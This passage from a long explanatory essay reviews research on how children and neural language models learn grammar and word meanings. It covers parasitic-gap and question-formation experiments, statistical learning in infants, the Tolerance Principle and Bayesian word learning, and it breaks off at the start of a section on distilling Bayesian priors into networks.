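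Wilcox, Futrell and Levy had earlier found that networks learn the basic link between question words and gaps, and many of the island rules. They took this as evidence against an innate bias. Lan and colleagues asked whether networks also know the exceptions. They gave seven models the beginning of such a sentence, up to "annoy", and checked whether "soon" or "you" was more probable as the next word. They also tested a similar pattern, called across-the-board movement, which has a gap in each of two phrases joined by "and", as in "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon".

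Six of the seven models gave the wrong word a higher probability most of the time. Their best scores were 18% on parasitic gaps and 30% on the "and" sentences. The seventh, GPT-3, scored 41% and 72%, and was trained on the equivalent of about 10,000 years of human conversation.

These scores may be unfair to the models, because "you" is so common that a model might favour it anywhere. So the researchers also used an easier test, comparing each sentence with a version that had "that" in place of "who" and no gap in the first part. A model passed if "who" made it favour "soon" over "you" more than "that" did, even if it still preferred "you". GPT-3 and another very large model did well on this test, but models trained on more realistic amounts of text still did poorly.

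Poor scores could mean that the text lacks the evidence, or that the networks are bad at using it. To tell these explanations apart, Lan and colleagues retrained a network on the same 90 million tokens of Wikipedia plus 200 invented sentences, which contained the two patterns in a simpler form than the test did.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps, right word more probable | 1.3% | 5.3% |
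| Parasitic gaps, gentler test | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| "And" sentences, right word more probable | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| "And" sentences, gentler test | 56.7% | 97.2% |

So the network could use the evidence once it was added, which suggests that ordinary text contains too little of it. If children learn the pattern from similarly poor evidence, they must bring something of their own. Lan and colleagues call this conclusion tentative, and they trained only one network. The added sentences began with "I know who John" and often ended with "soon", as the test sentences did. The researchers admit that a network could pass the gentler test merely by associating "who" with "soon". On the stricter test, the retrained network still got almost 95% of parasitic gaps wrong.

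Later results depend heavily on the model. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) reports that seven of eight models still preferred the ungrammatical sentences in the vast majority of cases. But in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 judged English parasitic gaps almost perfectly. A network can evidently learn the pattern from enough text, so the remaining dispute is about how a child learns it from so much less.

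The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found that networks trained on as many words as a child hears do much worse than children. Lan and colleagues think the most likely reason is that children have an innate bias that the networks lack. But neither experiment rules out the possibility that children are better general learners, or that seeing what people are talking about helps them.

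### When both rules fit

PoSH-Bench measures whether a network prefers correct sentences, but it doesn't show which rule the network has learned. Researchers can find that out with a miniature language in which they control every sentence. They train a network on statements and questions that fit both the first-verb rule and the main-clause rule, then test it on sentences for which the rules produce different questions. The main-clause rule turns "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" into a question starting with "Does", while the first-verb rule turns it into one starting with "Doesn't". A network scores 100% on these sentences if it always follows the main-clause rule and 0% if it always follows the first-verb rule.

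McCoy, Frank and Linzen found in 2020 that standard networks of an older type did not learn the main-clause rule this way. Only networks that were given the grammatical tree of each sentence learned it. Other researchers then saw similar failures in transformers, which suggested that the right bias had to be built in. But in 2023, Murty and colleagues kept training transformers long after the networks had mastered the training examples, and the networks switched to the main-clause rule.

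*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the disagreement to what the networks had to predict. In the studies where networks failed, they read a statement and predicted only the question, whereas in Murty and colleagues' study they predicted every word of both. When the researchers compared several training tasks on the same examples, networks that predicted every word averaged about 75% on the deciding English questions, and some reached 100%. No other task produced an average above 60%, even after the researchers varied the size and shape of the networks. The researchers suggest that nested structure is the simpler way to account for whole sentences, even if the first-verb rule is simpler for questions alone.

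They also found that a network can contain both rules at once. They took a partly trained network that scored 30% on the deciding sentences and switched off some of its attention heads, the components that connect words to one another. The remaining network scored 100% with one set of heads switched off and 0% with a different set switched off. Both of these smaller networks were usually still there at the end of training, even when the whole network had come to favour the main-clause rule.

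The examples matter as much as the task. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained each version of their network from 50 random starting points. The networks learned to form questions and to copy statements. The copied statements could be *centre-embedded*, meaning that a clause interrupts the main one, as "who doesn't sing" does in the walrus sentence. When none of the copied statements were centre-embedded, all 50 networks failed to learn the main-clause rule. When all of them were, the networks strongly favoured that rule, although nobody had shown them how to turn such a statement into a question.

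Mixtures of the two kinds of statement made the outcome hard to predict. Some networks kept swinging between the rules during training. Those that settled scored either 100% or 0% on the deciding sentences, and with some mixtures the random starting point determined which. Yet every network, including those that scored 0%, was perfect on new sentences of the familiar kind, so an ordinary test would not have detected the failures.

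More varied examples don't always lead networks to the right rule. Networks memorized the sentence structures they had seen when the copied statements contained fewer than five, and reliably adopted a general rule when the statements contained 50 or more. But when 99% of those statements were of the simpler kind that favours the first-verb rule, greater variety made the networks commit to the wrong rule.

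Pretraining can also affect which rule a model learns. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) describes work by Mueller and Linzen, who found that pretrained models learned main-clause-type rules more readily if their pretraining had begun with speech addressed to children. However, such a preference may not carry over to new material. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues trained networks in one language with many sentences showing that a verb agrees with its subject rather than the nearest noun, then continued training in English without such sentences. On their main test, the earlier evidence raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points when the first language was also English, 1.7 when it was German, and only 0.5 when it was Japanese. The benefit disappeared when the researchers gave the same English words different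 codes in the two stages, so what the networks had learned about structure was tied to particular words.

### Where a built-in bias helps and where it misleads

If a learner's extra knowledge comes from an innate bias, the learner should fill gaps correctly where the bias fits the truth and incorrectly where it doesn't. Some nativists accept that children would make such errors. They argue that there are "impossible" languages, such as ones with rules based on counting words, that people could use to communicate but children could not learn naturally. A child born among speakers of such a language should keep getting some sentences wrong in the same way. Nobody can run that experiment on a child, but Qin and colleagues' networks that scored 0% made this kind of error. They had learned everything in their lessons, then applied a wrong rule to every sentence the lessons hadn't covered.

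Incorrect teaching may override a bias that correctly fills gaps in the examples. Ahuja and colleagues added training examples that fitted only the first-verb rule, as a teacher who consistently made that mistake would. They could then find no part of the network that followed the main-clause rule, even though the network had preferred that rule, and so formed correct questions, when the examples fitted both. A stronger bias might have survived, but it would also resist correct teaching that contradicted it.

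We can use this account to make predictions only if we know what the bias is, and for networks that is hard to tell. Engineers designed the attention mechanism to connect words that are far apart, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this design may itself amount to a preference for nested structure. Kallini and colleagues found in 2024 that language models learn human-like languages more easily than artificial ones in which, for example, every sentence is reversed. This is some evidence of a bias, which could be specific to language or a broader preference for patterns that are easy to compress.

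The same transformer can learn either rule, depending on what it has to predict, which sentences it sees and sometimes only its random starting point. A network's bias is therefore not fixed from the start, as a child's innate bias would be, and knowing a student model's design is not enough to predict what it will do in cases its supervisor doesn't cover.

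## How much can be learned from the statistics of the input?

Networks of the same design can learn different rules from different examples. A learner may therefore get some of what it knows beyond its lessons from patterns that nobody pointed out in the examples. Infants pick up such patterns before they can talk.

### Finding words in a stream of syllables

Speakers don't reliably pause between words, so an infant who hears "prettybaby" has to work out where one word ends and the next begins. One clue is that "ty" often follows "pre", because the two belong to the same word, while many syllables can follow "ty". Psychologists call the chance of hearing a syllable, given the one before it, its *transitional probability*.

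In *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996) tested whether infants can find words from this clue alone. In one version, they invented the words "tupiro", "golabu", "bidaku" and "padoti". A speech synthesizer said each word 45 times in random order, never the same word twice in a row, with no pauses or stress. The result was two minutes of speech like "bidakupadotigolabubidaku".

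To find a transitional probability, divide the number of times a pair of syllables occurs by the number of times its first syllable occurs:

- Inside a word, "bi" occurs 45 times and "da" follows it every time, which gives 45/45, or 1.
- Across a boundary, "ku" also occurs 45 times, but any of the other three words can come next. "Pa" follows it about 15 times, which gives 15/45, or 0.33.

A drop in transitional probability therefore marks the end of a word. To test whether infants had noticed, the researchers repeated one three-syllable item for as long as the infant kept looking towards the sound. In the first experiment, 24 infants listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to the words and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in orders they had never heard. In the second, another 24 infants heard words and "part-words", such as "pigola", which joins the end of "daropi" to the start of "golatu".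 The infants had already heard the part-words in the stream, but still listened to them longer than to the words (7.60 seconds against 6.77). Infants often listen longer to what seems new. These are small differences between averages, so they show that infants as a group could tell words from part-words, but not that each infant had learned every word.

The words had also occurred about three times as often as the part-words, so the infants might simply have recognized the more common sequences. But two pairs of syllables can be equally common and still differ in transitional probability. If each pair occurs 45 times, but one pair's first syllable occurs 45 times and the other's occurs 90 times, the probabilities are 1 and 0.5. The same team's follow-up, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, controlled for how often syllables occurred together, and infants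 still distinguished the words from the part-words.

### From words to categories

A learner can also sort words into grammatical categories by counting which words come just before and after each word. "Dog" and "cup" often follow "the" and come before "is", while "eat" and "throw" often follow "can" and come before "the". Grouping words with similar neighbours produces categories that roughly match nouns and verbs, even if nobody has taught the learner about either. Reeder, Newport and Aslin found that people learning invented languages form categories in this way.

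Categories let learners use a word in phrases they haven't heard. Someone who hears "the wug is asleep" can class "wug" as a noun and then say "my wug".

### A rule or a statistic?

In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues asked whether infants can learn a pattern that doesn't depend on particular syllables. Seven-month-olds listened to sequences like "ga ti ga" and "li na li", in which the first and third syllables match. In the test, which used only new syllables, the infants listened longer to "wo fe fe", which breaks the pattern, than to "wo fe wo", which follows it.

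The infants had not heard "wo" or "fe" during training, so the transitional probabilities between syllables could not have helped them. Marcus concluded that they had learned an abstract rule that applies to any syllable. Critics replied that infants could track whether each syllable repeats the one before. "Wo fe fe" contains such a repeat, and none of the training sequences did. But a learner that can recognize a repeat of any syllable, including new ones, already has something quite abstract, so the two sides partly disagree about what counts as a rule.

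How a learner fills gaps in its input depends on which statistics it tracks. Aslin and Saffran (2025), in *Statistical learning*, point out that a learner could track infinitely many statistics, and argue that earlier learning and built-in constraints must narrow the choice. So statistical learning also needs an inductive bias. They add that infants generalize more broadly when they have encountered many different examples of a pattern.

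Neural networks may need far more examples than infants do. In earlier experiments, 14-month-olds learned a rule about word order from eight sentences. Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, gave a small language model strings of three invented words followed by the same words in a different order. The model showed no sign of having learned the rule after ten passes through 1,000 sentences, and began to learn it only with 2,000.

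### Learning a rare construction from common ones

English speakers can say "a beautiful five days", even though "a" normally goes with a singular noun and numbers normally come before adjectives. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, tested whether models could learn this construction without seeing it. They trained some models on 100 million words of text in which it occurred 2,448 times, and others on text with those examples removed.

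In the test, a model had to score each correct phrase above four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a beautiful days". Guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full text succeeded about 70% of the time, and models trained on text with the construction removed succeeded 47% of the time. The method used to detect the construction could have missed a few examples, but a control experiment suggested that this did not explain the result.

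To find out where the knowledge came from, Misra and Mahowald also removed constructions that are more common from the training text. The models rated the rare phrases lower when they had not seen phrases like "a few days", or sentences that treat an amount as a single thing, like "Five miles is a long way to go". Removing a large random sample of text lowered the ratings less. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" had almost no effect, although these phrases look more like the rare construction than the others do. The models also benefited from a cruder pattern in the text, where adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do.

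The researchers also replaced each real example of the construction with a scrambled one, like "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text scored 37% on a similar test of the scrambled form, and about 43% on the correct form, which they had never seen. The two tests aren't perfectly comparable, but evidence from elsewhere in the text seems able to outweigh a consistent error. The errors affected only about 0.02% of the utterances, however. A student whose labels all come from one supervisor has much less evidence to outweigh that supervisor's errors.

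Language models may infer an expression's grammar from other text more easily than its meaning. In *Unpacking Let Alone*, Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) studied sentences like "I couldn't lift the blue crate, let alone the red crate". They removed "let alone" and three related expressions from 100 million words of text, and models trained on the rest scored 92–98% on three tests of the grammar of "let alone", where guessing would give 25%. But the models did not learn that the red crate must be heavier. Even models trained on the full text passed only 5% of the tests of meaning, while the much larger GPT-4.1 passed 94%. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) likewise concludes that language models can learn what such expressions mean.

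Misra and Mahowald had to guess which constructions might help. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, instead used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence affects a model's answers. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they set aside the direct examples and found the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the text). They then trained new models without those sentences. Accuracy always fell further than when they removed similar sentences at random, and the median difference was about 12 percentage points.

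Many of the influential sentences shared part of the pattern's structure. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped models choose between "themselves" and "itself" in more complicated sentences. Removing indirect evidence generally lowered scores most on patterns that the models had learned poorly. But even a good score can depend on a small part of the training text. The models scored 82% on a pattern involving "only", and removing its indirect evidence lowered that score by 42 points more than removing random sentences did.

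Related sentences are not always enough. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed the direct examples of four patterns from much larger training sets, of up to 5.6 billion tokens. With the two largest sets, accuracy fell to about chance or below on three of the four. For example, accuracy fell from 86% to 54% on the use of words like "anymore", which fit "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore". The researchers had chosen the patterns because they seemed to depend on particular words or rare sentence types, which may be why the rest of the text helped so little.

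### Why children say "goed"

Learners also apply common patterns where they shouldn't, as when children say "goed". Children often say "went" at first, then sometimes say "goed", and eventually return to "went". Psychologists call this course U-shaped, because accuracy falls and then recovers. The fall is usually small. In 1992, Marcus and colleagues examined more than 11,000 irregular past-tense forms from 83 children and found a median error rate of 2.5%. Schuler, Yang and Newport cite a later estimate of about 8% in *Testing the Tolerance Principle*.

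Children make many more mistakes on some irregular verbs than on others. Marcus and colleagues found that the more often parents used an irregular form, the less often their child over-regularized the verb. The frequency of similar verbs may matter too. The linguist Charles Yang found that, among verbs children hear equally often, they were right about 80% of the time on "hurt" and "cut" but only about 35% on "draw", "blow", "grow" and "fly". He attributed the difference to how often children hear other verbs that follow the same pattern. However, "hurt" and "cut" are the same in the past and present, so a child who forgot to mark the past tense would get them right by accident.

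Aslin and Saffran note that parents rarely correct grammar, so correction is unlikely to be the main reason children stop saying "goed". The usual explanation is that each time a child hears "went", she remembers it better. Once she can reliably recall it, she no longer falls back on adding "-ed". If so, she should take longest to stop making mistakes on irregular verbs she seldom hears.

One finding by Marcus and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the idea that children simply follow the proportions in what they hear. Errors did not become more common as regular verbs made up more of a child's vocabulary. They began around the time the child started using "-ed" reliably on regular verbs, as though she had just adopted a rule.

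### How many exceptions can a rule survive?

Yang's *Tolerance Principle* is a proposal about when a child adopts such a rule. In Yang's *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, a speaker with a rule first searches a list of exceptions, starting with the most common, and applies the rule only if the word isn't there. A speaker without a rule has to keep every word on a list. The child adopts the rule if it makes the average search shorter.

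The calculation assumes that the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. For nine words, it works out like this:

| | Average steps to find a form |
|---|---|
| No rule, nine words on the list | 3.18 |
| Rule with four exceptions | 3.08 |
| Rule with five exceptions | 3.44 |

With four exceptions, each of the five regular words takes four steps, because the speaker has to check the whole list of exceptions first. The exceptions take 1.92 steps on average, so the overall average is (5 × 4 + 4 × 1.92) / 9 = 3.08. That is slightly quicker than having no rule, but with five exceptions the rule is slower.

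A rule over N words can tolerate up to about N / ln N exceptions, where ln is the natural logarithm. For N = 9, the limit is 9 / 2.197 = 4.1, or four exceptions. For N = 100, it is 100 / 4.605 = 21.7, or 21 exceptions. The tolerable share shrinks as vocabulary grows, from 40% of ten words to about 14% of a thousand.

The English "-ed" rule passes this test. Yang found 1,022 past-tense verbs in a large collection of speech to children, and 127 of them were irregular, which is under the limit of 147. The change from "sing" to "sang" fails the test. Of eight verbs ending in "-ing", such as "ring" and "bring", five don't follow this pattern, which is over the limit of three.

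The principle could also explain how children abandon a rule without being corrected. Young children sometimes say things like "I said them no", by analogy with "I gave them a book". Yang counted how many verbs of this kind allow the pattern. Among the 40 most common, 10 do not, which is just within the limit. Among the 50 most common, 16 do not, which is over the limit of about 13. A child who learns more verbs should therefore give up the general rule and remember which verbs allow the pattern. Hearing the same verbs more often would not have this effect, because it would not change the count.

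To test the principle, Schuler and colleagues taught nine invented nouns to children aged five to eight. Some nouns took the plural ending "ka", and each of the others had its own ending. The children then made plurals of new nouns. The seven who had learned five regular nouns and four exceptions used "ka" 91.7% of the time, while the eight who had learned three regular nouns and six exceptions used it only 16.9% of the time. Adults taught the same two sets differed much less, using "ka" 65% and 51.7% of the time.

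In both versions children heard the regular nouns most often, so "ka" was the most common ending even when most nouns didn't take it. Young children favoured the most common form in the "ka" and "po" experiments, but here they seem to have paid attention to how many different nouns took it.

But the result doesn't show that the limit is N / ln N. A child who adopted any rule that covered most nouns would have behaved the same way, because five nouns out of nine is a majority and three is not. A study of infants by Shi and Emond gives better evidence. After hearing 16 sentences, 14-month-olds generalized a rule that 11 of them followed, but not one that 10 followed. Ten is still a majority, but it leaves six exceptions, and the Tolerance Principle puts the limit at 5.77.

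The main criticism is that the principle often fails on records of real children's speech. *Intolerant Data* tested the principle's original form on eight children and found that seven contradicted it. Yang himself says the formula is an approximation that should hold only for fairly large N, and that nobody understands why it works so well for small N.

Critics also doubt that rules are all-or-nothing. *Familiarity, consistency, and systematizing in morphology* (Schumacher and Pierrehumbert, 2021) points to evidence that speakers extend irregular patterns to new verbs that sound enough like existing irregular ones. When Friedman and colleagues varied the share of exceptions in their model's training, its accuracy declined gradually, with no significant drop at Yang's limit. Repeating the same sentences also helped the model, although on Yang's account only the number of different items should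 matter. A student model may therefore have no sharp point at which it adopts or drops a rule, even if children do.

### Where frequency misleads

A learner that relies on the statistics of its input should depart from its teacher by following the most common patterns. These departures should be worst for rare exceptions that resemble many ordinary cases. For example, a model trained to check tax returns should be most likely to apply the ordinary rule by mistake when it sees an exemption that few people claim.

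Such errors should become rarer as the learner sees more evidence, whereas a strong innate bias could keep producing the same error. But the new evidence has to include the exceptions. A child stops saying "goed" because she keeps hearing "went", and more examples of "walked" would not help her. If a supervisor never labels the exemption, the model has to rely on what it learned in pretraining about similar cases.

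## Do children reason like Bayesian statisticians?

An adult points at a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep". A child can't tell from this whether the word means Dalmatians, dogs or animals. If the adult then calls two more Dalmatians "feps", all three meanings still fit, but "Dalmatian" becomes more likely, because an adult who meant "dog" would probably have pointed at another breed by now. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) say it would be a *suspicious coincidence* for all three examples to be Dalmatians if the word meant "dog", and argue that young children notice this.

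A learner who only tracked which things occur together would not notice any difference between hearing the word used for one Dalmatian and for three. In both cases, the word has gone with dogs every time and with Dalmatians every time.

### Bayes' rule and the size principle

Bayes' rule states how much to believe a hypothesis after seeing some evidence. The learner starts with how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand, which is its *prior*. She multiplies this by the *likelihood*, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. She does the same for every other hypothesis she is considering, then divides each result by the total so that they add up to 1. In symbols, for a hypothesis h and examples X:

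P(h | X) = P(X | h) × P(h) / Σ P(X | h′) × P(h′)

The sum runs over every hypothesis h′, including h itself.

To find the likelihood, suppose the adult picks examples at random from everything the word covers. If it covers s things, each has a 1/s chance of being picked, and the chance of any particular series of n picks is (1/s)ⁿ. A meaning that leaves out one of the examples gets a likelihood of zero. Among meanings that fit, each new example raises the likelihood of smaller categories relative to larger ones, which Xu and Tenenbaum call the *size principle*.

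Suppose 10 of 100 dogs are Dalmatians, and the child starts out thinking "dog" is 50 times as plausible a meaning as "Dalmatian", because adults name whole species more often than breeds.

| Dalmatians called "fep" | Likelihood if it means "Dalmatian" | Likelihood if it means "dog" | Odds from the examples alone | Odds after including the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 1/100 | 10 to 1 for "Dalmatian" | 5 to 1 for "dog" |
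| 2 | 1/100 | 1/10,000 | 100 to 1 for "Dalmatian" | 2 to 1 for "Dalmatian" |
| 3 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 1,000 to 1 for "Dalmatian" | 20 to 1 for "Dalmatian" |

The child can consider several meanings at once. To decide whether a terrier is a fep, she adds up the probabilities of all the meanings that include terriers. If the only candidates are "dog" and "Dalmatian", the total is just the probability of "dog", which is 5/6 (83%) after she has seen one Dalmatian called a fep and 1/21 (about 5%) after she has seen three.

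The prior is essential. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if a learner found every possible set of objects equally plausible, the best meaning for a word would always be the smallest set that fits, which contains only the examples. She would therefore never apply the word to anything new.

The size principle also explains why a sentence's long absence can be a clue that it is wrong, which Gold's learner could not use.

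### Three peppers or one

Xu and Tenenbaum tested how adults and three- and four-year-olds learn new words for animals, vegetables and vehicles. A frog puppet who spoke another language wanted all the "feps", and participants had to find them among 24 objects. After seeing one green pepper, adults extended the word to peppers of other colours 76% of the time. After seeing three green peppers, they did so only 16% of the time. These figures include the equivalent trials with dogs and trucks.

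Children showed the same narrowing, from 31% to 13%. But the children who saw three objects had also heard the word three times. In a second experiment the researchers therefore named the single object three times, and the drop was larger, from 40% to 6%. So the children apparently tracked how many different objects had the name, not only how often they heard it.

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) suspected a simpler cause. People who see three nearly identical peppers side by side can compare them, which draws attention to fine details and makes those details easier to remember. When the researchers showed adults the examples together, they found the earlier effect again (48% after one example, 11% after three). When they showed the three one after another, for a second each, the effect reversed (31% after one, 53% after three). Raising the number of examples to six did not restore the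 narrowing, although the size principle predicts that more examples should strengthen it.

Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, then ran 12 versions of the experiment with 600 adults online and reproduced both teams' results. The order of the trials mattered most. If participants saw the single examples first, three examples narrowed their guesses even when they appeared one after another. If participants saw the sets of three first, as they had in Spencer and colleagues' sequential experiments, the effect disappeared or reversed. Lewis and Frank suggest that someone who has just seen three green peppers treats the next one as a fourth. That is plausible, but then it should have mattered whether the fourth pepper had the same name as the others, and it didn't. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) also found that three examples narrowed people's guesses whether they appeared together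 or one after another.

The effect therefore seems real in adults, but the evidence from children is less clear. Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children*, repeated the experiment with 41 children and found an effect about a third as large. They also asked parents which categories each child knew. In their simulations of Xu and Tenenbaum's model, the effect grew as a child learned more categories, since a child who has no idea of Labradors as a group can't guess that "fep" means Labradors. The real children showed the opposite pattern, as those who knew fewer categories narrowed their guesses from 26% to 0%, while those who knew more did not narrow them at all. A second experiment, with coloured tape to make the three objects easier to tell apart, found the same pattern and no overall effect. The groups were small, but both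 experiments went against the model's prediction.

### Learning what to expect

After a single example, adults extended a word to the whole everyday category about twice as often as children did. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults have learned from experience that new words usually name such categories. A prior can therefore come from earlier learning as well as from birth.

Linda Smith and colleagues showed in 2002 that a few weeks of lessons can teach children to expect that a new object name applies to things of the same shape. They taught 17-month-olds four invented words, each of which named two toys that had the same shape but differed in colour and material. Afterwards the children extended new words to other objects of the same shape, which children without the lessons did not reliably do. The trained children also learned names for objects faster at home.

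Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum showed in 2007 that a Bayesian model can learn this expectation from equally few examples. They used an idea from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who imagined drawing marbles from bags. Suppose either every bag holds a single colour, black or white, or every bag is an even mixture. Five marbles drawn from a large bag are all black. The chance of this is 1/2 if bags hold one colour and 1/32 if they are mixed, which favours single-colour bags by 16 to 1. After three bags that each give five matching marbles, the odds are 16 × 16 × 16, or 4,096 to 1. One white marble from a fourth bag is then enough to predict that the rest of that bag is white.

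The shape lessons work in the same way, with words in place of the bags. A child who has learned that each word goes with one shape needs only one example to learn a new word. She will also make predictable mistakes with words like "wood" and "glass", which name materials. But she can't learn that shape matters unless she can already notice shape and consider that it might matter.

In 2011, Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier used this approach to ask whether a learner could discover that sentences consist of phrases inside phrases. Nativists use this knowledge to explain how children form questions. The researchers replaced each word in speech addressed to a child called Adam with its part of speech, then compared several kinds of grammar. Some only listed sentences or specified which word could follow which, while others built sentences from nested phrases. The prior favoured shorter grammars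 of any kind. The likelihood favoured grammars that allowed few sentences beyond those Adam heard, for the same reason that it favours "Dalmatian" over "dog".

These two preferences conflict. A list of sentences fits perfectly but gets longer with every new sentence, while a very short grammar allows a lot of nonsense. When the researchers used only the most common types of sentence, the simpler kinds of grammar did best. When they used the full variety, a grammar with nested phrases gave the best balance, although the learner had no built-in preference for one. That grammar could also handle a kind of complex question that was missing from the speech the learner was given.

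Robert Berwick, Noam Chomsky and colleagues replied that this misses the nativist argument. A learner may know that sentences contain phrases and still use a rule that ignores them, such as moving the first "is". The Bayesian learner also had nested grammars among its options from the start, and Perfors and colleagues built some of the candidates by hand. They accept that a child must be able to represent nested phrases. Their result undermines the claim that she must also be born preferring them, but it doesn't explain how she finds the right grammar among all the possible ones.

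### What the learner assumes about the teacher

The size principle holds only if the examples are a fair sample of what the word covers. Suppose the child points at three Dalmatians herself because she likes them, and each time the adult confirms that it is a fep. It is then no longer a suspicious coincidence that all three examples are Dalmatians. Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues describe a version of the model for such cases in *Learning Words in Space and Time*, in which three examples count no more than one. With the numbers in the table above, the odds would stay at 5 to 1 for "dog".

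Children seem to consider how examples were chosen. Lewis and Frank describe experiments in which learners narrowed their guesses only when an informed teacher had chosen the examples. Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz found something similar in 15-month-olds in 2010. An experimenter took three blue balls from a box and squeezed each to make it squeak. Infants then tended to squeeze a yellow ball too, as though any ball might squeak, if most of the balls in the box were blue, but they squeezed it less if most were yellow. Someone drawing at random from a mostly yellow box would be unlikely to get three blue balls in a row, so the experimenter had probably picked them because only blue ones squeaked.

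A learner may also have to work out what a teacher is talking about. Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2008) built a Bayesian model that simultaneously infers what a speaker intends to refer to and what the words mean. The model did well on recordings of mothers talking to their children.

These assumptions matter most when a teacher leaves something out. In 2011, Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues gave preschoolers a toy that squeaked, lit up, played notes and hid a mirror. The experimenter told some children she would show them how the toy worked, then demonstrated only the squeaker. With the others, she set off the squeaker as if by accident, cut the lesson short right after demonstrating it, or demonstrated nothing. The first group then played with the toy for less time than the others and found fewer of its other functions.

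Their inference was sensible from a Bayesian point of view. A helpful teacher who knew of four functions would probably have shown more than one, so showing only one is evidence that there are no others. In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after overhearing her teach another adult. This suggests that children explored less because they took the demonstration as a lesson meant for someone like them.

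A learner who assumes that her teacher knows everything relevant and would have mentioned it takes the teacher's silence to mean that there is nothing more to learn. This assumption saves effort when the teacher is well informed, but if the teacher doesn't know about the other functions either, it keeps the learner from knowing more than her teacher.

Children trust some teachers more than others. In 2004, Koenig, Clément and Harris showed three- and four-year-olds two speakers, one of whom named familiar objects correctly while the other called a ball a "shoe". When the two later gave different names for an unfamiliar object, children tended to believe the speaker who had been right.

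Bayes' rule can justify a child's distrust of a speaker who misnames familiar objects. Suppose the child thinks that half of all speakers are good ones, who name things correctly 90% of the time, and half are poor ones, who do so 50% of the time. The chance of getting three familiar objects wrong is 0.1³, or 0.001, for a good speaker and 0.5³, or 0.125, for a poor one. If a speaker gets all three wrong, the odds are therefore 125 to 1 that the speaker is a poor one.

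Children don't follow this calculation closely. Pasquini and colleagues found in 2007 that four-year-olds preferred the more accurate of two speakers even when both made mistakes, but three-year-olds did so only when one speaker was always right. Young children can also be too trusting. In a study by Vikram Jaswal and colleagues, an adult repeatedly told three-year-olds that a sticker was in one cup when it was in another, and many went on believing her. When she silently pointed to the wrong cup with an arrow, they soon learned not to follow it.

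In the experiments with two speakers, the children already knew what a ball was, so they could check what the speakers said. A learner without such independent knowledge can discover that her teacher is unreliable only if the teacher is inconsistent.

### Can a prior explain anything?

In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love published the best-known attack on this kind of research. They objected that researchers can make almost any behaviour look rational by choosing the prior and the set of hypotheses after seeing the results. For example, if children narrow a word's meaning, a researcher can say they are following the size principle, and if they don't, the researcher can say they had a strong prior for the broader meaning.

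Xu and Tenenbaum's model is partly open to this objection. It includes a preference for everyday categories such as "dog", and Jenkins and colleagues note that the strength of that preference is set to whatever value best fits the data. But Xu and Tenenbaum built the possible meanings from adults' ratings of how similar the objects looked, rather than inventing the rest of the prior to suit the results. When Jenkins and colleagues later used children's own ratings, the model still could not account for the children who knew more categories.

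Bayesian researchers usually answer that the framework can't be refuted, any more than a programming language can, but that each model built with it can. The results with children support this, since one model made a specific prediction that failed. The same results also show why critics remain unsatisfied. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that a Bayesian model might still work if it included what children know about how words are formed. That may be right, but if researchers can always add more prior knowledge to a theory, it is convincing only when someone measures that knowledge separately.

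Jones and Love also complained that Bayesian models do not describe the process by which children reason. Xu and Tenenbaum say they aim to explain what a learner's inferences achieve, not the psychological steps behind them. Defenders of these models do not think a four-year-old multiplies fractions. They treat the models as descriptions of the problem a learner solves, and leave other theories to explain how the brain solves it.

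The steps matter, though, to anyone who wants to predict behaviour. In *Learning Words in Space and Time*, Jenkins and colleagues simulated attention and memory with interacting groups of artificial neurons. Their model fitted Spencer and colleagues' results better than a Bayesian model did, even when they allowed the Bayesian model's assumption about how the teacher chose the examples to vary. But those results came from experiments in which the sets of three were shown first, so part of what the model explains by timing may be due to order.

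*Word learning as category formation* (Caplan, 2025) proposes a learner that forms a category step by step from examples and never compares a full set of hypotheses. Its behaviour matched people's in seven versions of the task, so behaviour that looks rational does not prove that a learner is calculating probabilities.

More examples do not always make people more cautious, either. A learner who stores examples and accepts whatever resembles them should accept a wider range of objects as examples accumulate, because there are more examples for a new object to resemble. *Is Generalization General?* describes experiments in which more examples narrowed people's generalizations in some tasks and broadened them in others. Knowing what an ideal reasoner would conclude isn't enough to predict which will happen.

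### Putting a prior into a network

Bayesian learners can learn from very few examples, but comparing hypotheses takes so much computation that they can't handle realistic amounts of language. Neural networks can, but they need far more examples. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to combine the two. Their method has three steps:

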